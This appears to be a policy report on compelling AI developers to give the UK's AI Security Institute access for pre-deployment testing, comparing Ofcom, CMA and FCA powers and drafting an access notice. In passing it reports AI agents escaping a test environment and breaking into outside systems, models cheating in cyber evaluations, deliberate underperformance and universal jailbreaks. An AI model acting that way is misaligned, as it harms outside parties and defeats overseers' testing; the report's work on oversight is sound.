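# Compulsion and enforcement tools for a UK frontier AI testing regime

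## The UK's voluntary testing arrangement and the tools regulators use

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model to customers or the public. AISI does this by agreement with developers. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or answer questions about one, and it cannot stop a release.

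Regulators of other British industries have more powers, including to demand documents, enter premises, delay mergers, impose fines and, in some cases, prosecute. Labour came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for frontier developers, but the government has not introduced a bill. Anyone drafting one would have to decide which of these powers would work on an uncooperative AI developer.

### AISI and pre-deployment testing

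The institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Ministers created it through a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), rather than an Act of Parliament. Its functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The paper said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also said that companies would share information with the institute voluntarily.

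Funding does not seem to be the institute's main constraint. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The department named four areas for early evaluations: misuse, safeguards, loss of control and harm to society. Misuse evaluations would test whether a model makes it meaningfully easier to do things like commit cybercrime or work towards a biological or chemical weapon. Safeguard evaluations would test how well a system's protections hold up against someone determined to get round them. Loss-of-control evaluations would look for an ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to attempts at intervention. The department expected to study harms to society, such as manipulation or discrimination, partly after release, from usage data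 and incident reports.

A pre-deployment test starts when the developer gives the testers access to a version of the model close to the one it plans to sell. The testers ask it specialist questions, set it long tasks such as breaking into a mock computer network, and try to find prompts that get past its safeguards. Some of these attacks run automatically, and people devise others by hand. The testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

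How much testers can learn from such a test depends heavily on the kind of access they have. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, they learn little about its underlying capability, so measuring that capability may require a version with the refusals and filters switched off. Testing those filters requires the version customers will use. Testers also need enough time, because a hurried evaluator can miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. The department acknowledged that evaluators sometimes underestimate what a system can do, and that evaluations may be unable to establish that safeguards are effective. A developer could therefore give AISI a few days with an unsuitable version and accurately describe this as cooperation, even though the testers would learn little.

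The arrangement dates from the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a May 2024 statement on Wired-Gov, MPs on a Commons committee described the outcome as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. They asked the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing before deployment. Publicity was about the only sanction available, because a developer that declined would not have broken the law.

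Testing remains voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one. The first of these risks was already more than theoretical, because AISI's access had been interrupted in September 2026. The committee wants a separate statutory regulator rather than new powers for AISI, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains.

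### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, made a similar commitment. Ministers initially planned a short bill for around the end of 2024. They delayed it into 2025, and by that summer they were talking about a broader bill in a later parliamentary session.

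The government had still not introduced legislation of this kind by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The closest equivalent was in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gave ministers powers, as yet unused, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content.

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer attributed the delay to ministers' fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said ministers had pointed to Europe, where, in the peer's view, regulation had damaged innovation. The peer also observed that the same ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do so on AI safety. This is a critic's account of the government's motives, but it fits the sequence of events reasonably well.

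Pressure grew over the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face. In early August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if it seemed a useful way to protect the public. ITPro's *Reports*, which relayed the interview, took this to include a legal requirement to test before deployment. Narayan did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also stressed that Britain's position was unusual, since only the United States shared its access to frontier models before release. The best argument for keeping the voluntary arrangement is that it has secured access most governments do not have, which a clumsy statute might put at risk. That argument is weaker if developers can withdraw the access whenever they choose.

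On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told the chair of a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

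Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave the fullest statement of policy on 30 November, in evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI had written to him that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. His response was mainly diplomatic. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in November 2027, under Britain's presidency. Independent checks on developers would be one of its four guardrails. At home, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not make either compulsory.

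When the committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), a short report in a small business publication, reports this answer and adds that the government had set no timetable. Burnham accepted, however, that safeguards might have to start before the summit, and he mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as an existing but incomplete route to new requirements. The next day, Khan (2026) replied in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws".

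On the day Burnham gave evidence, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to improve the model's safety. No British authority could have ordered that delay or stopped the company from cutting it to three weeks.

### An enforcement case from start to finish

The government currently relies on existing regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised this approach because many regulators deal with some AI harms and no single body coordinates them. Ministers nonetheless stressed the role of those specialist regulators in their reply of 20 November. None of them is responsible for testing frontier models, but their powers are the obvious ones for Parliament to draw on.

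Three UK regulators have the most relevant experience. Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms, post and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, the safety of online services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers, acts against cartels and abuses of market power, and enforces consumer law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms and markets behave.

Ofcom's investigation of Royal Mail shows how such a regulator proceeds. In January 2014 Royal Mail announced new wholesale prices for companies that collect bulk post from businesses and pay Royal Mail to deliver it. Under the new terms, a company that delivered some of its letters itself would pay more for the rest. Whistl, the only rival building a delivery network of any size, complained to Ofcom. Ofcom opened an investigation under the Competition Act 1998, which forbids a dominant company from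 abusing its position.

Ofcom then had to find out what had happened. The Act lets a regulator send a company an information notice, which is a formal demand for documents, data or answers, backed by sanctions. AISI has no such power. Royal Mail's internal papers became part of the evidence about the purpose of the new prices.

In July 2015 Ofcom sent Royal Mail its provisional finding, known in competition law as a statement of objections. This sets out the regulator's case and evidence so that the company can answer before the regulator reaches a decision. Royal Mail argued that nobody had ever paid the new prices, because the opening of the investigation had suspended them, and that an equally efficient competitor could have coped with them. Ofcom rejected these arguments. In August 2018 it decided that Royal Mail had broken the law and fined it £50 million.

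Royal Mail brought a merits appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. In a merits appeal, the tribunal can replace the regulator's decision with its own. A company can challenge many other public decisions only through judicial review, where a court checks whether the decision was lawful, rational and fair but does not remake it. The tribunal dismissed Royal Mail's appeal in November 2019, and the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal in May 2021.

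Ofcom won at every stage, but the case took more than seven years. Whistl had given up delivering letters in 2015, before Ofcom reached its provisional finding. On that timetable, a penalty for releasing an untested model would come long after the developer had replaced the model several times. The comparison is a little unfair, because Royal Mail's case depended on contested economics, and it is much easier to establish whether a company answered a notice by the deadline. Still, the case suggests that a testing regime should not rely too heavily on punishment after the event. The measure that affected Royal Mail immediately was the suspension of its prices at the outset, which did not require Ofcom to prove anything.

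### Civil and criminal sanctions

The £50 million was a civil penalty, a fine that a regulator imposes without a criminal conviction, so nobody at Royal Mail got a criminal record. Ofcom had to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not to have occurred.

A criminal sanction requires a conviction in a criminal court, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court can impose punishments that a regulator cannot impose by itself, including prison for individuals. The same statute often provides for both kinds of sanction. If a Royal Mail manager had deliberately shredded papers that Ofcom had demanded under the Competition Act, the manager would have committed an offence, regardless of how the pricing case ended.

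For a body that tests AI models, the difference between civil and criminal penalties matters partly because of what it could prove. A refusal to provide a model leaves a clear record, so a regulator could prove it to either the civil or the criminal standard. But if a developer supplies a weaker version than the one it later releases, it may have meant to mislead the testers, or it may have kept training the model after the test. Evidence that deception is the more likely explanation could support a civil penalty but fall well short of what a conviction requires.

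### What the evidence can show

Evidence about these powers comes from the record of voluntary testing, existing regulatory statutes, laws and bills written for AI, regulators' enforcement records, and court judgments. Each source is relevant to a different question, and it is easy to infer too much from any one of them.

A statute shows what a regulator may order but not whether anyone has given the order, as the unused powers in the Crime and Policing Act illustrate. Drafters can use laws and bills written for AI to see how other legislators have defined a frontier model or a reportable incident. However, most of these laws are too new to have much history of use, and a bill may change or fail before it becomes law.

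Enforcement records are the place to find out whether companies obey. No one could work out from the text of the Competition Act how Royal Mail's case went, especially how long it took. However, published cases are a skewed sample, because they leave out companies that complied quietly after receiving a letter and breaches that no regulator noticed. The lessons are also hard to apply to AI, because Royal Mail could hardly leave the country, while most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China.

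Judgments show whether an order survives a challenge from a well-represented company. They are the most carefully tested evidence but also the narrowest, because a court decides only the point the parties bring to it, under the wording of one Act. For example, the tribunal's view of letter prices would not settle whether a regulator may demand a model with its safeguards removed.

The record of voluntary testing is the only evidence that directly concerns frontier models and AISI, and it can help establish what compulsion would have to add. If developers already provide suitable versions in good time, a legal power would mostly guard against their changing their minds. If they provide access but choose which version is tested, when, and for what, a bare duty to "cooperate" would leave those choices with them, so the statute itself would have to settle them.

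## What voluntary testing has and has not secured

By February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, AISI had begun testing models before their release. It has since gained more access than would be expected of a body without legal powers, but the events of September 2026 suggested that the US government, as well as the developers, can interrupt that access.

### AISI's access to models

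The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists individual evaluations but gives no total. The broadest claim about coverage comes from Narayan, the AI minister, at a hearing on 8 July transcribed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not say the same of other developers, such as Meta, and he did not know whether it was true of the first generation of models. It may well not have been, since in May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access.

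Developers have sometimes given AISI impressively deep access to their models. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later Anthropic gave AISI a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute examined for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. By July 2026 AISI was attacking the systems that developers use internally to monitor their own models. It also runs cyber tests on terms that an ordinary customer could not obtain. Some safety filters are disabled and the models have access to the open internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

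Timing is harder to judge. Narayan told the July hearing that AISI gets its first look "well before deployment". Earlier in the session, Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, had said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a compressed testing window had left it with only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, but he did not answer either point directly. If Maynard was right, AISI was unable to finish its testing even though both companies had agreed to it.

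OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises a similar doubt. On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI had tested Astra the previous week, the same week OpenAI released it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the test as a sign of AISI's close work with developers. The tests may have started earlier, but the reported dates are consistent with AISI having had only a few days.

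### The interruption of September 2026

A warning had come on 12 June, when Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive, a legally binding order that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released both models only days before, suspended them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. Access later resumed.

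On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences work, to approved American organisations but did not give AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access but did not explain its decision about AISI.

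In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes more of the letter). Anthropic had therefore not singled AISI out, but Britain's safety testers had no better access to Mythos 5.1 than any other foreign organisation.

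On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had finished with Astra first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have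 complied. It is unclear whether the White House made the request before Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1.

Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine went beyond the evidence in presenting this as the end of an American block on foreign testing. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, as The Indian Express points out, and Narayan did not identify all the models involved. The one he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his announcement does not establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

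The difference between the June directive and the September request matters for anyone drafting a statute. A company that faces an informal request from Washington and a legal duty in Britain has good reason to comply with the British duty. But a company under a binding American order cannot lawfully obey both governments, and a British fine would not change that.

### What developers and former employees told MPs

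The Commons business committee questioned the industry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, followed by representatives of those two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

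The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company decides for itself what counts as unsafe and whether its model qualifies, and the committee found that their thresholds differ. OpenAI's witness, Tom Duff Gordon, gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the company had scrapped because the model "didn't refuse enough" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). This is evidence of restraint, since abandoning a flagship product is expensive, but MPs cannot infer from it whether another developer would have released the same model.

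Officials confirmed that AISI still depends on developers' consent for access, gives no verdict on any model and cannot block a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

MPs also heard how OpenAI and Anthropic would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause a model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* notes that both promises are limited because the company would judge whether the evidence was convincing and does not always control a model that another firm hosts.

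The former employees had most to add on disclosure. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of their evidence, they described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. AISI may never learn that a developer has left something out if the people who know stand to lose money by saying so. These witnesses had left their companies over safety and were unlikely to be neutral, but their account of the incentives is plausible, and a regulator could check much of it by reading the contracts.

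The companies disagreed on what should follow. Booth-Smith favoured mandatory rules, while Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's witness preferred to talk about standards when an MP asked whether he supported a legal framework. Meta's witness pointed to Britain's existing regulators.

### How quickly incidents came to light

Several models broke into outside systems during training or testing in 2026, and the public learned of some incidents much sooner than others. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, soon after it happened. Australian officials did not reveal until 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to files on a government health data portal (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). OpenAI apologised for taking months to identify the problem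 and inform the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

AISI had an incident of its own, which gives a rough benchmark for how quickly incidents can be disclosed. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI published an account on 4 August, so it is possible to publish within seven days of detection, at least for a public body with no commercial interest.

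The Australian delay included the time OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done and the time it then took to report it. A legal duty to report would mainly shorten the second. If the deadline ran from discovery, it could even encourage developers not to look very hard for incidents. Any duty to report would therefore need a duty to monitor alongside it.

### Five failures a compulsory regime would have to cure

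Testing can fail in five ways: testers may get no access to the model, get access too late, or get an unsuitable version; the developer may give them inaccurate information; or nobody may act on the results.

The plainest is refused access. Mythos 5.1 is a documented case, although the US government may have been partly or wholly responsible.

The evidence that access came too late is weaker. Maynard's claim about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is specific, and Narayan did not rebut it, but it is still one MP's account. The Astra timetable is a reason to ask whether access came too late, but it does not show that it did.

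The GPT-5.5 episode is the best evidence of access too shallow for proper testing, and that evidence also rests on Maynard. AISI seems to have usually had better access from the large American developers. A statute would mostly need to protect the depth of access AISI already gets and extend it to developers that have never offered it.

Missing information is a documented problem, since OpenAI's delay left the Australian government uninformed for months. That a developer might lie to AISI is only a fear. Test results can also mislead even when the company is honest, and penalties for false statements would not solve that problem. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has studied how to detect models that deliberately underperform.

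Ignored findings are the most serious of the five and have the least evidence behind them. There appears to be no public case of a developer releasing a model over AISI's objection, but such a case would be hard to recognise because AISI gives no verdict that a developer could visibly defy. There is also no obvious regulator to take over. When a peer asked Narayan in February which regulators could block an AI system before deployment, his main example was the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

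### The case for cooperation

Britain has access that most governments lack. In July Narayan said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by statute, and he attributed Britain's access to the expertise AISI had built up. He did not rule out legislation, but he thought its supporters should have to show that it would produce a better outcome.

This argument has some merit. A developer's engineers can tell a tester which safeguard they are worried about. A formal demand would usually not produce that information, because a regulator has to know what to ask for. AISI's work also seems to have been useful to the companies. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours across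 several generations of models (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). Developers might have made the same progress without AISI, but a company that hands its model over through lawyers and gives only the minimum the law requires would probably learn less from the testing.

A developer could also ask whether it is safe to hand over a model with its filters off, given what happened on AISI's systems in July. Compulsion would do little about models developed in China. AISI and its American counterpart could test Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), but a British notice would be unlikely to get them earlier access to its successor.

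The weakness in Narayan's case is that it relied on an outcome that changed within eight weeks, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. At the October hearing, two of AISI's main partners told MPs they wanted mandatory rules, which suggests that legislation would not necessarily damage their relationship with AISI. But they did not ask for a power to take their models for testing, and OpenAI's first choice was incident reporting, which would be much less intrusive. On balance, cooperation seems the better way to run tests, but it is unlikely to ensure that they happen. A legal power held in reserve could ensure that without replacing cooperation, provided AISI rarely had to use it.

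### A hypothetical developer

Legal tools are easier to compare when applied to the same company. Suppose an American developer with a small London office and worldwide revenue of £40 billion a year plans to release a new frontier model in 20 working days. AISI wants to test the model first, including a version without its safety filters.

Some penalties look trivial beside the hypothetical developer's revenue. It takes in £50 million, the amount Ofcom fined Royal Mail, roughly every eleven hours. The deadline is a bigger difficulty. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Narayan made his announcement 29 working days later. A dispute of that length would outlast the developer's timetable, so the model would be on sale before the dispute was resolved. The developer could also delay testing without refusing access. It could spend three weeks negotiating the terms, hand over the customer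 version on day 16, and leave AISI five days to test it.

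## Notices that compel information, tests and access to a model

If the hypothetical developer hands over the customer version on day 16, AISI can only complain. Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA could have served an information notice much earlier in their own sectors, backed by the threat of a fine or prosecution. Three Acts are the obvious sources of wording that AISI could use.

### What regulators can already demand

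Ofcom has the broadest power. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require any information it needs for its online safety work, including information that the recipient would have to create. It can send a notice to social media platforms, search engines and anyone else who appears to have the information or to be able to get it. A frontier developer with no regulated service of its own could therefore receive one, for example if Ofcom wanted to know how readily a model produces child abuse images. Because the power is limited to online safety work, Ofcom could hardly use it to find out whether the model helps people make nerve agents.

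Ofcom can also make a provider let an official watch remotely as its algorithms run, or see the results of a test as they come in. Only providers of regulated services and certain connected businesses have to allow this.

Every notice must explain why Ofcom wants the information, and the recipient must ensure that its answer is accurate in all material respects. Ofcom can require a provider to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance, which makes it harder for a request to get lost in a large company. During an investigation, Ofcom can also summon the provider's current and former employees to an interview. A similar power would be useful to AISI because former employees of AI companies have told MPs about restrictive contracts, and a contract is a much weaker reason to stay silent when the law requires an answer.

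A regulator can use these powers even when a company is cooperating. Ofcom says in its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) that it generally expects to use a formal notice to confirm information a company has volunteered if it intends to rely on that information in a decision. It may also send a notice because the company has asked for one.

The CMA's equivalent power came into force on 1 January 2025, as Green, White and colleagues (2025) explain in *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK*. It is part of a regime in which the CMA designates the largest technology companies with entrenched market power and writes rules for each of them. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act) lets the CMA demand information relevant to that work from anyone. A notice under this section can require the recipient to perform a specified test, or to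 change how it usually treats some or all of its users. If the CMA thought a search engine was ranking a rival unfairly low, it could order the company to rank results differently for a sample of users and report what they clicked on.

Amazon called these powers "unprecedented" in its response to a consultation on the CMA's guidance. It exaggerated about tests, because Ofcom's power to require them had taken effect a year earlier, but the power to alter a live product does seem to be new.

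Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require an authorised firm to provide information or documents that the FCA reasonably needs. The section does not mention generating information or running tests.

Section 165A of the same Act could affect AI developers. As it stood in September 2019, it let the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, demand information from a company that provided any service to an authorised firm, but only if the service, or a failure to provide it, was likely to pose a serious threat to the stability of the financial system. Before demanding information, the regulator normally had to give reasons and consider the company's response. A developer whose model ran inside several large banks might meet the stability test, but the regulator would get documents about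 the model rather than access to it.

| | Online Safety Act | DMCC Act | FSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a notice | Providers of regulated services, connected businesses, and anyone who appears to have the information | Anyone, if the information is relevant to the digital markets regime | Authorised firms, other companies in their groups, and some others |
| What the regulator can demand | Existing or new information; remote viewing of systems and tests | Existing or new information; a specified test; a change in usual conduct | Information and documents |
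| Time limit | Set in the notice; at least seven days for remote viewing | Set in the notice | A reasonable period, or without delay if an officer has written authority |
| When the regulator can order a skilled person report | The provider may be breaking the rules or at risk of doing so | The company has a designation or is under investigation | Any matter on which the regulator could demand information |

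None of these powers exempts trade secrets, but all three Acts exempt legally privileged material, which broadly means confidential communications with lawyers and documents prepared for litigation. The exemption should not cover a model's weights (its numerical parameters). It might cover a safety assessment commissioned by the company's lawyers, so a developer that expected a notice would have a reason to have its lawyers commission its most awkward reviews.

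### Skilled person reports

A regulator may not have the expertise to assess a complicated system itself. All three Acts let it order a skilled person report, in which an independent expert examines a question, usually at the company's expense. The regulator can choose the expert or tell the company to appoint someone the regulator has approved.

Under section 166 of FSMA, the FCA can commission a report purely to diagnose problems, without suspecting that anything is wrong, although it warns that the findings could lead to enforcement. This power would suit AI better than Ofcom's or the CMA's, because a developer that has not yet released a model has probably not broken any rule.

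A financial firm and its suppliers must also give the expert all the help the expert reasonably requires, and the regulator can ask a court to order them to give it. Ofcom's version of this duty also covers people who used to work for the provider. The DMCC Act is the most specific. It requires a company to give the expert access to the premises, equipment, services, information and individuals that the expert reasonably needs.

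Skilled person reports would probably be too slow for a release that is 20 working days away, because someone has to find the expert, check for conflicts of interest and agree terms. Few organisations could do the work, and some of them may depend on the developers they would be reviewing for business. Tests for weapons capabilities may also involve secrets that the government would not share with a contractor.

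Reports would work better for questions that do not depend on a release date, such as whether a developer's monitoring would notice an agent breaking into an outside system. OpenAI took months to identify what its agent had done in Australia. A regulator would learn more from an expert's inspection of OpenAI's monitoring than from the company's assurance that it had improved.

### How far "perform a test" goes

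A power like the CMA's to make a company perform a test might be enough for some evaluations. AISI could put 5,000 biology questions in a notice, and the developer would run them on its model and return the answers.

Looking for ways past a model's safeguards is different because a tester tries a prompt, reads the refusal, changes the wording and tries again, possibly for hours. Under the DMCC Act, the company performs the test and the CMA receives the results. If the company disobeys a notice, section 71 lets the CMA obtain access to observe the test. Ofcom's remote viewing power has the same limitation, since it lets officials watch a test but not control it. An official could perhaps tell the developer's employee what to type next, but running thousands of attacks this way would be slow and laborious. It would also show the developer the test prompts, which it could then train the model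 to handle.

The model's unreleased status is also a problem. Ofcom can watch algorithms "used by a service", which may not include a model still in development. The CMA's power is slightly broader, because it can require a company to vary its conduct towards "potential users". But the CMA would still need a reason connected with digital markets, and the danger of a biological weapon would not qualify.

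The CMA's version of the skilled person report comes closest to hands-on access. The expert can insist on access to a company's services, so could reasonably ask for an account and use it to query the model. Parliament could borrow this wording, although the CMA could not use the power for general safety testing.

A regime for frontier models would therefore need a new power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, recommended in July 2026 that a dedicated regulator be able to compel access to models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute also wanted the regulator to set conditions for release. That is a much larger step, and Parliament could create the access power without it.

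### A draft access notice

Suppose Parliament lets AISI serve an access notice, a formal demand that a developer allow it to evaluate a model. AISI serves the hypothetical developer with one on day 1 of the 20 working days before release.

The notice would cover the version the developer intends to release. AISI was reportedly unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the developer would have to supply a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On release day it would supply another hash and a list of the filters and instructions surrounding the model. AISI could then check whether customers were getting what it had tested. A developer could invent a hash, but that would be a plainly false statement, which is easier to punish than a vague assurance. The best precedent is section 165 of FSMA, which lets a regulator require a firm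 to verify information and authenticate documents.

A version without refusal training is harder to demand. Developers can usually switch off the filters around a model, and the CMA can make a company vary its usual conduct, which is close to ordering it to do this for one test account. But training builds refusals into the model itself. The developer may have an earlier copy that lacks them, or may have made one for its own testers, and the notice would require access to any such version. If none exists, the developer would have to make one. Ofcom and the CMA can order a company to generate information, but a court might well decide that a modified model is not information. There is no clear precedent for demanding such a version, so the statute should cover it expressly.

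Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers may show customers only a summary, but AISI would get the full text. This text can reveal that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately underperforming, though it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Ofcom's remote viewing power is a close precedent, since it covers information that shows in real time how algorithms operate.

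Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Testers use it to find out how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, or to reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. None of the three Acts gives an outsider the right to alter a company's product like this. AISI could get most of the benefit by requiring the developer to fine-tune the model itself, on examples AISI supplies, and then to let AISI test the result. This would be a specified test much like those the CMA can order, and the altered model would never have to leave the developer's systems.

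The notice would also have to cover how many queries AISI can make, because a model may behave differently from one attempt to the next and AISI may need to repeat a challenge many times. A fixed number would soon be out of date, so the notice would give AISI the same limits as the developer's own safety testers, free of charge. There is no precedent for setting a volume of use, and the closest is the duty to give a skilled person all the help they reasonably require. Ofcom's powers are subject to a proportionality test, and a similar test would let the developer contest an excessive demand.

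The precedents for staff support are stronger. Ofcom and the CMA can require a company to name a responsible senior manager, and Ofcom can demand an explanation of any document it receives. AISI's notice would also require an engineer to answer technical questions within one working day. This would prevent a developer from providing a login and then ignoring AISI's questions, though its staff would be less candid than if they were cooperating voluntarily.

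The testing window would open on day 6 and last ten working days. Five working days' warning matches the seven days' notice Ofcom must give before remote viewing. The last week would give AISI time to report and the developer time to respond. FSMA refers only to a "reasonable" period for ordinary requests, and a well-advised developer could spend much of the 20 days arguing about what is reasonable. Parliament should therefore set the minimum periods in the Act. Even so, an access notice would not stop the developer from bringing the release forward to day 10, so AISI would need a separate power to delay it.

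The developer would also have to tell AISI about later changes, such as further training, new tools or weaker filters, before they took effect. This duty would last until six months after release. Ofcom can require information at specified intervals, and the CMA can make a company collect information that it would not otherwise collect. Those powers are precedents for requiring regular reports, but there is no exact precedent for a duty that arises with each change. AISI should also be able to require a monthly list of planned releases, because it cannot serve a notice on day 1 unless it knows that a release is coming.

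### Security, trade secrets and liability

A developer could object that testing would expose its weights to theft. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its filters, and a government laboratory that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target. The draft notice largely avoids this problem because all of its tests work remotely, while the weights stay on the developer's own servers.

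The defence think tank RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. It also recommends that developers and evaluators use standard terms for levels of access, from "black-box", where the tester sees only questions and answers, to "white-box", where the tester can examine the model's internals. With such terms, a notice could specify the lowest level of access that would answer AISI's question. Most of the access in the draft is black-box or slightly deeper. RUSI's full paper, *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), acknowledges Google's support for the project, although its conclusions are not necessarily Google's.

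Remote access still leaves some risk, because a thief who obtained AISI's login could query a model that refuses nothing. AISI's own incident in July is a good reason to set rules for the tester. The Act should require AISI to run dangerous tests on isolated systems, log every query, delete sensitive outputs when it no longer needs them, and tell the developer promptly about any breach. The information-gathering sections of the three Acts do not set technical standards like these for the regulator, so the drafters would have to write them from scratch.

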